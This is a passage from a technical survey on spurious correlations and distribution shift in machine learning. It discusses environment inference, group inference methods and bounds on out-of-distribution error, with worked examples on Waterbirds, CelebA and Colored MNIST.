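The right side describes a process that draws the spurious feature first, generates the label from it, and then generates the formerly stable feature. Lin and colleagues construct each step from random numbers. The resulting data have the same distribution as before, but the two features have swapped roles.

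The theorem does not imply that both processes are equally plausible. Anyone who knows that people label digits by their shape can immediately rule out one of them. But this knowledge is about how the labels were produced, and no algorithm can extract it from the pixels and labels.

### How environment inference picks a feature

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, developed EIIL for data without environment labels. The method starts with a reference model, usually one from ordinary training. If Φ(x) is the model's representation of an input, it is invariant across two environments when

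E[Y | Φ(x), e₁] = E[Y | Φ(x), e₂]

EIIL gives each training example a probability of belonging to each environment and adjusts these probabilities until the reference model violates the condition as much as possible. It then uses IRM or group DRO to train a new model on the inferred environments.

Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the worst violation comes from putting the examples where that feature agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. For the bird photographs, this would separate usual backgrounds from unusual ones.

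Color is the stronger feature in the colored digits, so an ordinarily trained model relies on it and EIIL splits the data by color. A model trained on that split then learns to ignore color, which is a mistake when color is the stable feature.

Creager and colleagues showed that EIIL's success depends on the reference model. They varied the label noise while color agreed with the label 85% of the time on average. With more than 20% noise, shape predicted the label less well than color, and EIIL matched or beat IRM with the original environments. With less than 10% noise, ordinary training already produced a model that used shape, and EIIL failed. When they instead used a reference model that relied only on color, EIIL did well at every noise level. So EIIL works if someone supplies a reference model with the right bias, and otherwise depends on ordinary training to produce one.

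On Waterbirds, ordinary training produced a reference model that EIIL could use to infer useful groups. Training with group DRO on those groups raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups.

### Information that breaks the tie

Recording the attribute is the most direct solution. Once someone has decided that color is the attribute and recorded it, the plug-in estimator gives the CSV of any classifier.

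Environment labels can also be enough to identify the unstable feature. If color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while shape stays at 75%, color must be the unstable feature. The strength of a feature's association with the label in the pooled data does not show whether the feature is spurious. *FiLoRA*, a 2026 paper on controlling which features a model uses, finds that in data on film genres and recordings of acted emotions, spurious features often carry as much information about the label as relevant ones, or more.

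When nobody has recorded the environments, Lin and colleagues use auxiliary variables such as the time or place of each observation. Write A for these variables. Their method, ZIN, learns a function ρ(A) that divides the examples into environments, and at the same time trains a classifier with the penalty

Σ_k [ R_k(shared classifier) − R_k(classifier fitted to environment k) ]

Here R_k is the loss in environment k, and both classifiers use the same features. The penalty is large if a classifier fitted to one environment does much better there than the shared one. The function ρ is chosen to make the penalty as large as possible, while the features are chosen to make it small.

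Two conditions determine whether this works. In terms of H, the uncertainty about the label that remains when certain variables are known, they are

- H(Y | stable features, ρ(A)) = H(Y | stable features) for every ρ
- H(Y | spurious feature) − H(Y | spurious feature, ρ(A)) ≥ C > 0 for each spurious feature and some ρ

Under some further assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the stable features if its auxiliary variables meet two conditions, and fails if either condition is not met. The auxiliary variables must add no information about the label once the stable features are known, and they must reveal a change in each spurious feature's relation to the label.

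EIIL has no such guarantee because its environments can violate the condition on stable features. It can assign each example separately, so it could put all the digits labeled 1 in one environment and all the others in the second. The environment would then determine the label, and even shape would look unstable.

In a simulation, a spurious feature matched the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of a time series and 70% in the second half, while a stable feature matched it 90% of the time throughout. ZIN, given the time of each example but no environment labels, had a worst accuracy of 85.4% across four test environments. The worst accuracy was 85.5% for IRM with the true environments, 57.3% for ordinary training and 16.8% for EIIL.

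Results are less clear with real auxiliary variables. Trained on satellite data from outside Africa, ZIN classified land cover in Africa with 66.1% accuracy when A was location and 62.5% when A was climate. EIIL reached 64.8% without either variable, and ordinary training reached 58.3%. According to Lin and colleagues, the result for climate was weaker because climate helps predict land cover, which violates the condition on stable features.

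They also trained models to recognize smiles in CelebA when smiling was correlated with gender. The worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one other annotation as A, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. Ordinary training also reached 47.6%, while IRM with the gender labels reached 75.0%. One of the seven annotations was high cheekbones, which a smile can produce, so it is doubtful that all seven met the condition. Annotations of other attributes can therefore partly replace the missing gender labels, but a developer cannot confirm from the results on the training data that the conditions hold.

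### How much the environments must differ

Environment labels are no help if the spurious correlation is the same everywhere. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study how different the environments have to be. They assume that inputs and labels follow Gaussian distributions and that the label is a linear function of k stable directions among d input dimensions, plus noise. In their main example, the other d − k directions depend on the label differently in each environment e:

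X_spurious = μ_e Y + noise

The number γ measures how far apart the environments are. For given values of the stable features, the mean of each spurious feature can differ between environments. γ is the root mean square, over all values of the stable features, of the largest such difference at each value. If μ_e is the same in every environment, γ is zero and no method can identify the stable directions, even with unlimited data.

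A positive γ does not guarantee recovery, because one spurious feature can differ greatly between environments while others stay the same. Zhou and colleagues prove that recovery is possible, except in rare coincidences, if the differences between the vectors μ_e span all d − k spurious directions. This takes at least d − k + 1 environments, or 17 if 4 of 20 features are stable. Fewer may be enough if the spurious features have a simpler structure.

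If the differences are also large enough in every spurious direction, the critical number of examples per environment is

n* = C · k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

where |E| is the number of environments and C depends on the noise and related properties of the data. With fewer than half of n* examples, every method has an error above some fixed level in the worst case. With more than twice n*, some method has an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Halving γ quadruples the number of examples needed.

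The number of examples needed to detect a difference between environments in how often an attribute agrees with the label is roughly inversely proportional to the square of that difference. In the colored digits, if color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, the difference is twice its standard error with about 100 examples from each. If the rates are 82.5% and 87.5%, the difference is half as large, and establishing it equally well takes about 400 examples from each.

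In simulations with 20 features, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly identified stable features from 20% to 100%. Raising the number of examples from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100%. These results agree with the theory only qualitatively, because the usual setup had 16 spurious features and four environments, too few to cover every spurious direction.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy for IRM rose from 74% in a "low-diversity" setting to 86% in a "high-diversity" one. However, Zhou and colleagues created the high-diversity setting by removing the bias that the environments shared, which makes the task easier for any method. Ordinary training, which ignores environments, gained more, from 68% to 84%.

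### Enough data but no efficient algorithm

Even when the environments contain enough information, finding the stable features may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct a family of problems in which a single stable direction combines a few unknown features out of many. Two environments that differ by a constant amount are enough to identify this direction. An exhaustive search can find it using a number of examples polynomial in the problem size, but takes exponential time. Any polynomial-time algorithm that came close to the right direction would also solve a problem they assume to be hard.

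That assumption is unproved. It says that examples can be generated in polynomial time with a hidden combination of a few features that predicts the label. Under the assumption, an exhaustive search can find the combination from polynomially many examples, but no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the underlying problem with constant probability. The motivation comes from the planted clique problem, in which someone hides a small set of mutually connected points in a large random network. Researchers widely believe that finding a sufficiently small hidden set is hard, but Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their assumption follows from this belief.

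The result also concerns learning a good classifier more than measuring dependence. In the construction, the feature that changes between environments is a separate, visible number, and its relation to the label is easy to check. A developer could drop this feature and get a classifier that satisfies separation with respect to it. The difficult part is finding the hidden combination that makes the classifier accurate.

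Zhou and colleagues list several kinds of structure that make recovery easier. In one, the spurious features' correlations with the label clearly vary between environments, while the stable features' correlations do not. They suggest that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds have roughly this structure, so the hardness result does not explain failures on those data sets.

### Why group inference works on standard tests

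Most methods that infer groups without attribute labels assume that a network learns the spurious feature before the stable one. If it does, the examples it gets wrong early in training are mostly those where the spurious feature is misleading. Lin and colleagues' theorem does not rule out these methods, because the assumption adds information that can distinguish the two features.

There are conditions under which it holds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) considers a linear model with a stable feature of strength β_c, which always agrees with the label, and a spurious feature of strength β_s, which agrees with probability α. The spurious feature dominates early learning if

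β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

When gradient descent starts from zero, the two sides are proportional to how fast the features' weights grow. The spurious feature has to be about 1.11 times as strong as the stable one at α = 0.95, and twice as strong at α = 0.75.

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a similar result for a two-layer network. The correct label depends on whether two input values are equal, so neither value is informative alone. A third value, the shortcut, agrees with the label in most examples. The network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. As the number of input dimensions grows, the network's accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0 on the rest, even with enough data to learn the correct rule if the shortcut were absent.

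The full result requires the share of examples that contradict the shortcut to shrink towards zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when this share stays constant, the network eventually also learns the correct rule. They point out that popular methods rely on such assumptions about learning without theoretical justification.

If the spurious feature is too weak, a search for minority examples may find none. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) identifies these examples by checking whether their features lie closer to the average of another class than to the average of their own. In some classes no example meets this criterion, so the method has to leave those classes out.

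Group inference often uses attribute labels indirectly, too. Many methods that infer groups in the training data still need group labels in the validation data to specify which bias to address, as *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares results for Just Train Twice (JTT) with and without validation group labels. JTT trains a model and then retrains with more weight on the examples the model got wrong. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

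| Data set | Ordinary training, no group labels | JTT, no group labels | JTT, group labels in validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.2% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 48.3% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 65.1% | 72.6% |

Without group labels, JTT barely beat ordinary training on Waterbirds and did worse on the other two datasets. The figures in the last column come from earlier work, so differences in implementation may explain part of the gap, but they can't easily explain 33 points on CelebA.

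Group labels are not always necessary. Gourabathina and colleagues' method reached 90.1% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA without them. It instead assumes that the groups that need help are those where an ordinary model gives the correct label a low probability. On Waterbirds, the standard validation set also helps because it has an even mix of backgrounds, so a developer who picks the model with the best accuracy in its worst class already favors models that do well on unusual backgrounds.

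### When inferred groups fail

In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) give two criteria that inferred groups must meet before training for invariance across them can remove a shortcut. They assume that stable and spurious features are independent within each class.

The falsity exposure criterion requires that no spurious information predict the label in the same way in every group. Otherwise the model can keep using that information without violating invariance. The label balance criterion requires the classes to occur in the same proportions in every group. Otherwise the same score corresponds to a different label probability in each group, even for a model that uses only stable features. Training for invariance would then penalize a model that satisfies separation.

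Splitting examples into those that follow the shortcut and those that contradict it meets both criteria on Colored MNIST and nearly meets them on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds training set has 3.31 landbirds for every waterbird among photographs with usual backgrounds, and 3.29 among the others. In CelebA, however, blond people would make up about a quarter of a group of blond women and dark-haired men, but only 2% of a group of blond men and dark-haired women. Methods that only reweight examples may work despite this difference, because the criteria concern training for invariance.

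A second spurious feature can make the split fail even when the labels are balanced. Suppose a digit's color and a small patch in the image both tend to agree with the label, color more often, and are independent of each other within each class. The split then follows color. The patch has the same relation to the label in both groups, so a model trained for invariance across them will use it.

Chen and colleagues built such a data set, on which a model that used only shape would score 75%. When they chose models by accuracy on data like the training set, ordinary training and EIIL with IRM both scored 50.6% on the test set. IRM scored 50.7% even with the true split into majority and minority examples, so the problem was the kind of split, not errors in inferring it.

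Their own method divides the examples into more groups until the reference model's prediction no longer helps predict the label within a group, then reweights the classes to balance them. The method raised test accuracy to 62.5%, but its guarantee still requires a reference model that uses only spurious features.

On MNLI, EIIL's groups had very different class proportions, with ratios of 2.87 and 0.17 between two of the labels. Chen and colleagues tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words no longer indicate entailment. Ordinary training scored 64.9%, EIIL 65.4% and their method 69.1%. The reference model was built from handmade features of sentence structure, so someone had already chosen which kinds of features might be shortcuts.

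### Blurring the training images

Early mistakes are useful only if a developer knows when to stop training and examine them, and choosing that moment usually requires group labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, August 2026) describes a method that works on a fully trained network. It heavily blurs each training image and, if the predicted class changes, puts the image in a separate pseudo-group within its class. The network then trains again from the same starting point, with each pseudo-group sampled equally often.

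On Waterbirds, this gave the following results.

| Group | Training images | Prediction changed by blurring | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, pseudo-groups | Test accuracy, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
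| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were used. The method needs no group labels, but it relies on the assumption that a network classifies most examples by a shared rule and memorizes the exceptions one by one. Kumar argues that memorized examples are more fragile, so blurring them changes the network's predictions more often.

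The choice of blur may add its own assumption. Heavy blurring removes fine detail but preserves coarse structure and color, so it could erase the features that identify a bird while leaving the background visible. A network that had learned both cues would then rely on the background, and its predictions would change for birds on unusual backgrounds even if it had memorized nothing. If the spurious attribute were a fine detail, such as a small watermark, the same blur might remove it instead. Kumar tested one data set with one training run and did not vary the amount of blur, so these explanations remain possible.

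The pseudo-groups are also too impure to replace the true groups when estimating CSV, because only 169 of the 462 flagged images (37%) had an unusual background. Suppose that the developer of the invented bird classifier flagged held-out photographs at the same rates, and that flagged and unflagged photographs in the same true group had equal error rates. The gap between pseudo-groups would be about 0.06 for landbirds and 0.20 for waterbirds, giving an estimated CSV of 0.13 instead of 0.30. If the flagged photographs were harder to classify than others with the same background, the estimate would be higher and could exceed the true value. The developer would have to record the backgrounds of some photographs to find out which case applies.

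## Bounds and predictions that use other information

A developer who cannot record backgrounds may still have unlabeled photographs from the place where the classifier will run, training data from several sites, or test results for other models. Researchers have used each kind of information to bound or predict error on new data. Each method replaces the missing background information with an assumption.

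If the backgrounds in the test data are independent of the class, the invented classifier's error rises from 0.045 to 0.18. The CSV bound of 0.345 holds for this test distribution and for every other correlation shift.

### The classical domain-adaptation bound

In domain adaptation, a developer has labeled data from a training distribution P and mostly unlabeled data from a test distribution Q. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the classical bound for this problem. It covers every two-class classifier f in a chosen set H, such as all networks with a particular architecture. If risk is the error rate, then

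R(Q, f) ≤ R(P, f) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The divergence d(P, Q) measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers in H can change from training to test:

d(P, Q) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of | P(h(X) ≠ h′(X)) − Q(h(X) ≠ h′(X)) |

The last term is the lowest total error that any one classifier in H has on the two distributions:

λ = min over h in H of [ R(P, h) + R(Q, h) ]

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with this lowest total. If f is wrong on a test example, then either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. The test error of f is therefore at most the test error of h* plus the rate at which f and h* disagree on test data. This rate is at most ½ d(P, Q) higher than their rate of disagreement on training data. They can disagree on a training example only if at least one of them is wrong, so their training disagreement is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining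 these inequalities gives the bound.

The developer can estimate the divergence without labels, because it depends only on how often classifiers disagree. But the estimate needs a lot of data. For a linear classifier with ten input features and 10,000 unlabeled photographs from each distribution, the theorem adds a sampling term of about 0.60 at 95% confidence. The proof requires only half of this, but 0.30 is still a large addition to an error rate.

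Without test labels, the developer cannot compute λ, however much other data they have, because they can neither identify h* nor measure its error on the test distribution. Suppose H contains only classifiers that use nothing but the background. Half of all photographs show water both before and after the shift, so the distribution of backgrounds does not change and the divergence is zero. But labeling birds by their background gives an error rate of 5% in training and 50% in the test data, so λ is 0.55. The developer can observe only the training error and the divergence, which add up to 0.05.

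Now suppose H also contains a classifier that always recognizes the bird, so λ is zero. This classifier and the one that uses the background disagree exactly on birds with unusual backgrounds, which make up 5% of the training photographs and 50% of the test photographs. Half of the divergence is therefore 0.45, and the bound for the invented classifier is 0.495. No other pair of classifiers could give a larger divergence, because only 45% of the photographs move from one group to another.

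The classical bound adds the same 0.45 for every classifier in H, even one that ignores backgrounds, because the divergence does not depend on the classifier being tested. When backgrounds are recorded, the limit based on the classifier's own gap equals the actual increase of 0.135. But the classical bound also covers new kinds of input, changed class frequencies and changed labels, none of which CSV covers.

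### Searching for a critic that disagrees

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, adapt this idea to a single classifier. They compare f with another classifier c, which they call a critic, and define the disagreement discrepancy as

Δ(f, c) = Q(f(X) ≠ c(X)) − P(f(X) ≠ c(X))

If the critic always gave the correct label, every disagreement would be a mistake by f, and Δ would be exactly the rise in error. The developer does not have such a critic for the test data. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore search for a critic that agrees with f on training data and disagrees with it on test data as much as possible. They assume that the discrepancy of this critic is at least as large as the discrepancy of the true labels. With n_P training examples that the developer held out and n_Q unlabeled test examples, the bound is then

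R(Q, f) ≤ R_emp(P, f) + Δ_emp(f, c) + √( (n_P + 4n_Q) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_P n_Q) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.11.

The reason for the assumption is that the search chooses the critic to make f appear inaccurate, whereas the true labels were not chosen for that purpose. But the critic can use only its inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics that receive either the network's features or its class scores. The following table shows the consequences for three classifiers if the backgrounds become independent of the class, ignoring sampling error. The classical bound assumes that H contains both the perfect bird classifier and the background classifier.

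| Classifier | Training error | Test error | CSV bound | Classical bound | Disagreement bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented classifier | 0.045 | 0.18 | 0.345 | 0.495 | 0.333 to 0.495 |
| Ignores the background | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Uses only the background | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

For the invented classifier, a critic that labels every bird by its background has a discrepancy of 0.288. This is larger than the true increase of 0.135, so the bound holds. A more flexible critic could reach 0.45. In the second row, the features have the same distribution on both backgrounds within each class, so no critic can detect a change, and the bound is exact.

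The third row shows how the assumption can fail in a pure correlation shift. The features contain only the background, and each background is as common in the test data as in training. Every critic therefore has a discrepancy of zero, even though the error has risen tenfold. Real networks are usually less extreme because their features also contain information about the class, as the retraining experiment of Seo and colleagues suggests.

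Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image data sets with many kinds of shift, including new hospitals, later satellite images and corrupted photographs. They reported separate results for domain-adversarial training, which makes a network's features on training and test inputs hard to tell apart. The last column gives the average distance between the bound or estimate and the true error rate.

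| Method | Held, domain-adversarial training | Held, other training | Average distance, other training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic uses features | 100% | 100% | 0.281 |
| Critic uses class scores | 75.0% | 98.9% | 0.150 |
| Critic uses class scores, no sampling term | 41.7% | 75.6% | 0.083 |
| Earlier estimate from the classifier's confidence | 18.3% | 30.0% | 0.067 |

The earlier method estimates the error rather than bounding it, so some of its estimates should be too low. But 70% of them were too low, and they tended to be furthest off when the true error was high. The critic's bound was much safer but less precise.

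Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted the weaker results for domain-adversarial training. Checking whether a critic with discrepancy Δ agrees with f distinguishes training inputs from test inputs with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2. Training that makes the inputs hard to distinguish therefore suppresses critics with a large discrepancy, even if f still makes many mistakes on the test data.

Apart from sampling error, the bound holds if and only if the assumption does, so these percentages are direct evidence about the assumption. The 11 data sets do not include Waterbirds, CelebA or a similar test, so the percentages do not provide direct evidence about pure correlation shifts.

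### A flaw in the search

The search for a critic needs a smooth loss, because a count of disagreements has no gradient that an algorithm can follow. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, December 2025) proved that Rosenfeld and Garg's loss can lead to the wrong critic when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic.

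Let r be how common an input is in training relative to the test data. If r is below 1, a critic gains more from disagreeing on the test data than it loses on the training data, so the best critic disagrees with f there. With K classes, however, the critic that minimizes the smooth loss still agrees with f whenever

K / (2K − 2) < r < 1

For ten classes, this covers inputs that are between 0.56 and 1 times as common in training as in the test data. The search then underestimates the discrepancy, so the bound can be too low. For two classes the range is empty, so the flaw does not affect tasks such as Waterbirds.

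The problem is that the disagreement loss compares the score of f's chosen class with the average score of the other classes, but a critic disagrees with f whenever any other class scores higher. Marchant and colleagues replace this loss with −log(1 − p), where p is the critic's probability for the class that f chose. The new loss does not depend on how the critic divides the remaining probability among the other classes, and they prove that minimizing it together with cross-entropy on the training data leads to the best critic.

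The new loss found a larger discrepancy than the old one in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. When the researchers altered half of the test images to make the bound fail, the new loss found the largest discrepancy of three losses every time. But when δ was small, the bound failed more often than the stated rate δ with both the old and the new loss. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess in their tests without domain-adversarial training. The replication included domain-adversarial models, which may explain part of the difference. A better loss improves the search for a large discrepancy, but the bound can still fail if the true labels violate its assumption.

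### Variation between training environments

With data from several environments, a developer can observe how much a feature already varies and try to infer how much it might vary elsewhere. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, define the variation of a feature φ across a set of environments E as

V(φ, E) = max over y, e, e′ of ρ( P_e(φ | y), P_e′(φ | y) )

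where ρ is a distance between distributions, such as total variation. The variation is zero if the feature has the same distribution in every environment within each class. They also measure how informative a feature is by how far apart its distributions in different classes are, using the environment where each pair of classes is closest.

An expansion function s connects the training environments to the complete set in which the classifier might run. For every sufficiently informative feature, it must satisfy

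V(φ, all) ≤ s( V(φ, training) )

The function must be increasing, with s(x) ≥ x, and must approach zero as x does. A feature that hardly varies in training therefore cannot vary much elsewhere. If no such function exists, Ye and colleagues call the problem unlearnable.

They bound err(f), the highest risk in any environment minus the highest risk in a training environment. The classes must be equally common in every environment. Let V_sup be the largest variation of any weighted combination of the network's d features, with the weights scaled to length 1. The combinations matter because two features can each have a stable distribution while the relation between them reverses. If the final layer is linear and the loss is a sum of bounded losses for the separate outputs, then

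err(f) ≤ constant · s(V_sup)

For other final layers, s(V_sup) is raised to the power α²/(α + d)², where α describes how quickly the tails of the feature distributions fall and d is the number of features. This version can be almost useless for a large network. With the 2,048 features of ResNet-50 and α = 10, the exponent is about 0.00002, so even s(V_sup) = 0.01 becomes more than 0.999.

Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For a broad class of expansion functions, they construct a problem in which the best classifier with a small variation ε has

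err(f) ≥ constant · s(ε)

In this problem, one feature's relation to the label is stable, and another's varies more in new environments than in training. The expansion function can determine how fast the error grows, but the result does not apply to every problem. The two bounds also use different distances between distributions, so they do not match exactly.

### Who supplies the expansion function

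The training data do not determine s, because s describes environments the developer has not seen. Ye and colleagues call it unknown in practice. Deriving it requires knowledge of how the environments can differ.

In Colored MNIST, only the relation between color and label changes, and the function is a straight line:

s(ε) = ε · (range of color–label agreement in all environments) / (range in the training environments)

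If color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in another, and 10% at test, the agreement rate has a range of 0.1 across the training environments and 0.8 across all three, so s(ε) = 8ε.

The same reasoning applies to the birds. Suppose the training photographs come from two sites, where 97% and 93% of each class have the usual background, and any share is possible elsewhere. The share has a range of 1 across all possible sites and 0.04 across the training sites, so s(ε) = 25ε. The invented classifier's error rate on waterbirds is 0.062 at one training site and 0.078 at the other. Multiplying the difference of 0.016 by 25 gives 0.40, which equals the gap in error rate between waterbirds on land and on water. Adding 0.40 to the error of 0.051 at the worse site gives an upper limit of 0.451.

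This calculation requires knowing how common the backgrounds are at each site, but not the background of each photograph. It also multiplies sampling error by 25, so the developer would need about 32,500 waterbirds from each site to reduce the standard error of the 0.40 to 0.05. If 95% of each class had the usual background at both sites, the variation in training would be zero and no expansion function could exist, but a developer who recorded the backgrounds could still measure CSV.

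To see whether expansion functions exist for real photographs, Ye and colleagues plotted about two million features from networks trained on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four visual styles. Some uninformative features barely varied in training but varied a lot elsewhere. Once the researchers left out features with an informativeness below 0.15, they could draw an expansion function above all the remaining points, but they needed data from the test environments to do this. Such a function also always exists for a finite number of points if every feature varies at least a little in training. The plot therefore suggests the function's shape for these four styles but doesn't guarantee that the same function would hold for another style.

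The variation can help choose between models even when s is unknown. Ye and colleagues selected the model with the highest validation accuracy minus a multiple of its average feature variation. Compared with selection by validation accuracy alone, this raised average test accuracy from 84.9% to 86.6% on PACS, from 67.1% to 68.1% on Office-Home and from 75.7% to 76.3% on VLCS. The correct multiple depends on s, so they had to estimate it from the spread of accuracy and variation among the candidate models.

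*HYPO* (Bai, Ming and colleagues, 2024) proposes a training loss that provably limits variation across training environments. Its informal statement of the error bound omits the expansion function s, which makes low variation in training look sufficient. The full result still needs s to apply to new environments.

### Accuracy on the line

A simpler approach is to predict a model's OOD accuracy from its accuracy on held-out training data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, recount that Miller and colleagues found a strong positive relation between the two in 2021, across many models and data sets. This pattern became known as accuracy on the line. In the formal version, there is a slope a and a small tolerance ε such that

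| Φ⁻¹(acc_P(f)) − a · Φ⁻¹(acc_Q(f)) | ≤ ε

for every model f, where acc_P and acc_Q are the accuracies in training and test. The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

To use the pattern for prediction, a developer needs labeled test data for some earlier models to find the slope. The developer must also assume that the new model follows the same line, which only test labels could confirm.

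For a correlation shift, the CSV of each model shows when this assumption is reasonable. If the share of birds with usual backgrounds falls from 95% to 50%, and every model does better on the usual backgrounds, then

R(Q, f) = R(P, f) + 0.45 · CSV(f)

Models with the same CSV rank in the same order on the training and test data. But if a new model lowers training error by one percentage point and raises CSV by more than about 2.2 points, its test error is higher than the old model's. For example, the invented classifier is 95.5% accurate on the training data and 82% accurate on the test data. A classifier that ignored the background and was right 93% of the time in every group would be 2.5 points less accurate on the training data but 11 points more accurate on the test data.

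### When label noise reverses the relation

Sanyal and colleagues found that the relation can reverse when a model memorizes wrong labels. The features that determine the correct label cannot explain a wrong one, so the model has to use other features to fit it. In their theory, a linear classifier uses some signal features and k nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label. The shift adds a random amount to the nuisance features only. The result requires three conditions:

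- The weights on the nuisance features lie between τ and M in absolute value.
- The average shift pushes against these weights, with a strength of at least γ.
- The classifier's scores are small enough for the shift to overcome. If C is the highest score, then C must be at most kτγ.

For an input with a positive score, the shift then turns the score negative with probability at least

1 − exp( −k (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²) )

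where σ measures the spread of the shift in each feature. For example, let τ = 0.1, M = 0.2, γ = 0.5, C = 2 and σ = 0.5. The probability is at least 22% with 50 nuisance features and at least 99% with 100. More training data can make the problem worse, because a fixed rate of label noise then produces more wrong labels to memorize. In simulations with 20% label noise, larger training sets improved accuracy on the training distribution but reduced OOD accuracy.

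In the theorem, the inputs themselves shift, so it does not describe a pure correlation shift. The experiments are closer to one. The researchers trained networks of different widths on Colored MNIST until they fitted every training label. Accuracies on the training and test distributions rose together when there was little label noise, but moved in opposite directions when there was a lot.

A larger experiment used satellite images of five kinds of building or land use. Each kind was paired with a particular region of the world, and 90% of the training images followed this pairing. The researchers trained about 400 networks, in some cases after adding label noise with a probability of 0.5, and tested them on images from a later period.

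| Label noise | Region goes with label | Network fits all training labels | Relation between training and test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| No | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Yes | Yes | No | Positive but weaker |
| Yes | No | Not specified | Almost none |

In this experiment, the reversal needed label noise, a spurious correlation and a network that memorized the noise. The noise level is much higher than in most curated data sets, so the experiment shows that a reversal is possible, but not how often it happens. Label noise may not be the only cause. In 2023, Teney, Lin and colleagues reported negative relations on several real-world data sets.

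### Reversals inside a positive average

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, showed that the relation between training accuracy and test accuracy can be positive on a complete test set but negative on a large part of it. They trained hundreds or thousands of models for each task and recorded which test examples each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of a given size on which models with higher training accuracy tend to do worse. They found each subset with one set of models and tested it with another, so the result does not depend on quirks of the models used in the search.

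The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Test data | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from a new collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
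| Terra Incognita, animals at a new camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation between training and test accuracy was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the subset. This is possible because a large improvement on a few examples can outweigh a small decline on many. If a better model is two points less accurate on 77% of the examples and 20 points more accurate on the other 23%, its overall accuracy is about three points higher.

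Random subsets kept the strong positive relation, while subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples showed almost no relation. Difficult images or wrong labels alone therefore do not explain the reversals. A change in class frequencies does not explain the X-ray result either, because 39% of the subset and 38% of the full test set had no medical finding. However, one category of lung-lining (pleural) conditions was more common in the subset, at 68% compared with 61%.

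That difference is a clue to what the models depend on, but it does not identify a spurious attribute. OODSelect chooses examples by whether the models classify them correctly, and those results can reflect any trade-off between kinds of patient. To find the cause, researchers would have to record candidate attributes of each X-ray and compare the models' losses across those attributes within each class.

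## Training against the gap

A developer who can estimate CSV can also try to reduce it during training. Yi and colleagues add the estimate to the ordinary training loss:

R_emp(P, f) + λ · CSV_est(f)

The constant λ controls how much the gap counts. If the training data include attribute labels, CSV_est is the plug-in estimate. If they don't, it is the largest loss minus the smallest in each class.

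### What λ means

When the attribute has two values, the penalty amounts to a change in the weights of the groups. Let p be the share of a class that has the attribute value with the higher loss. The class then contributes

(p + λ) · (higher group loss) + (1 − p − λ) · (lower group loss)

About 5% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set are on land. Yi and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for this data set, so if waterbirds on land have the higher loss, their weight rises from 0.05 to 0.15 and the weight of waterbirds on water falls from 0.95 to 0.85. These weights match a population in which 15% of waterbirds are on land, so λ is the share of each class that moves to the harder background. At λ = 0.95, all the weight in this class is on waterbirds on land, which is the exact worst case for a correlation shift.

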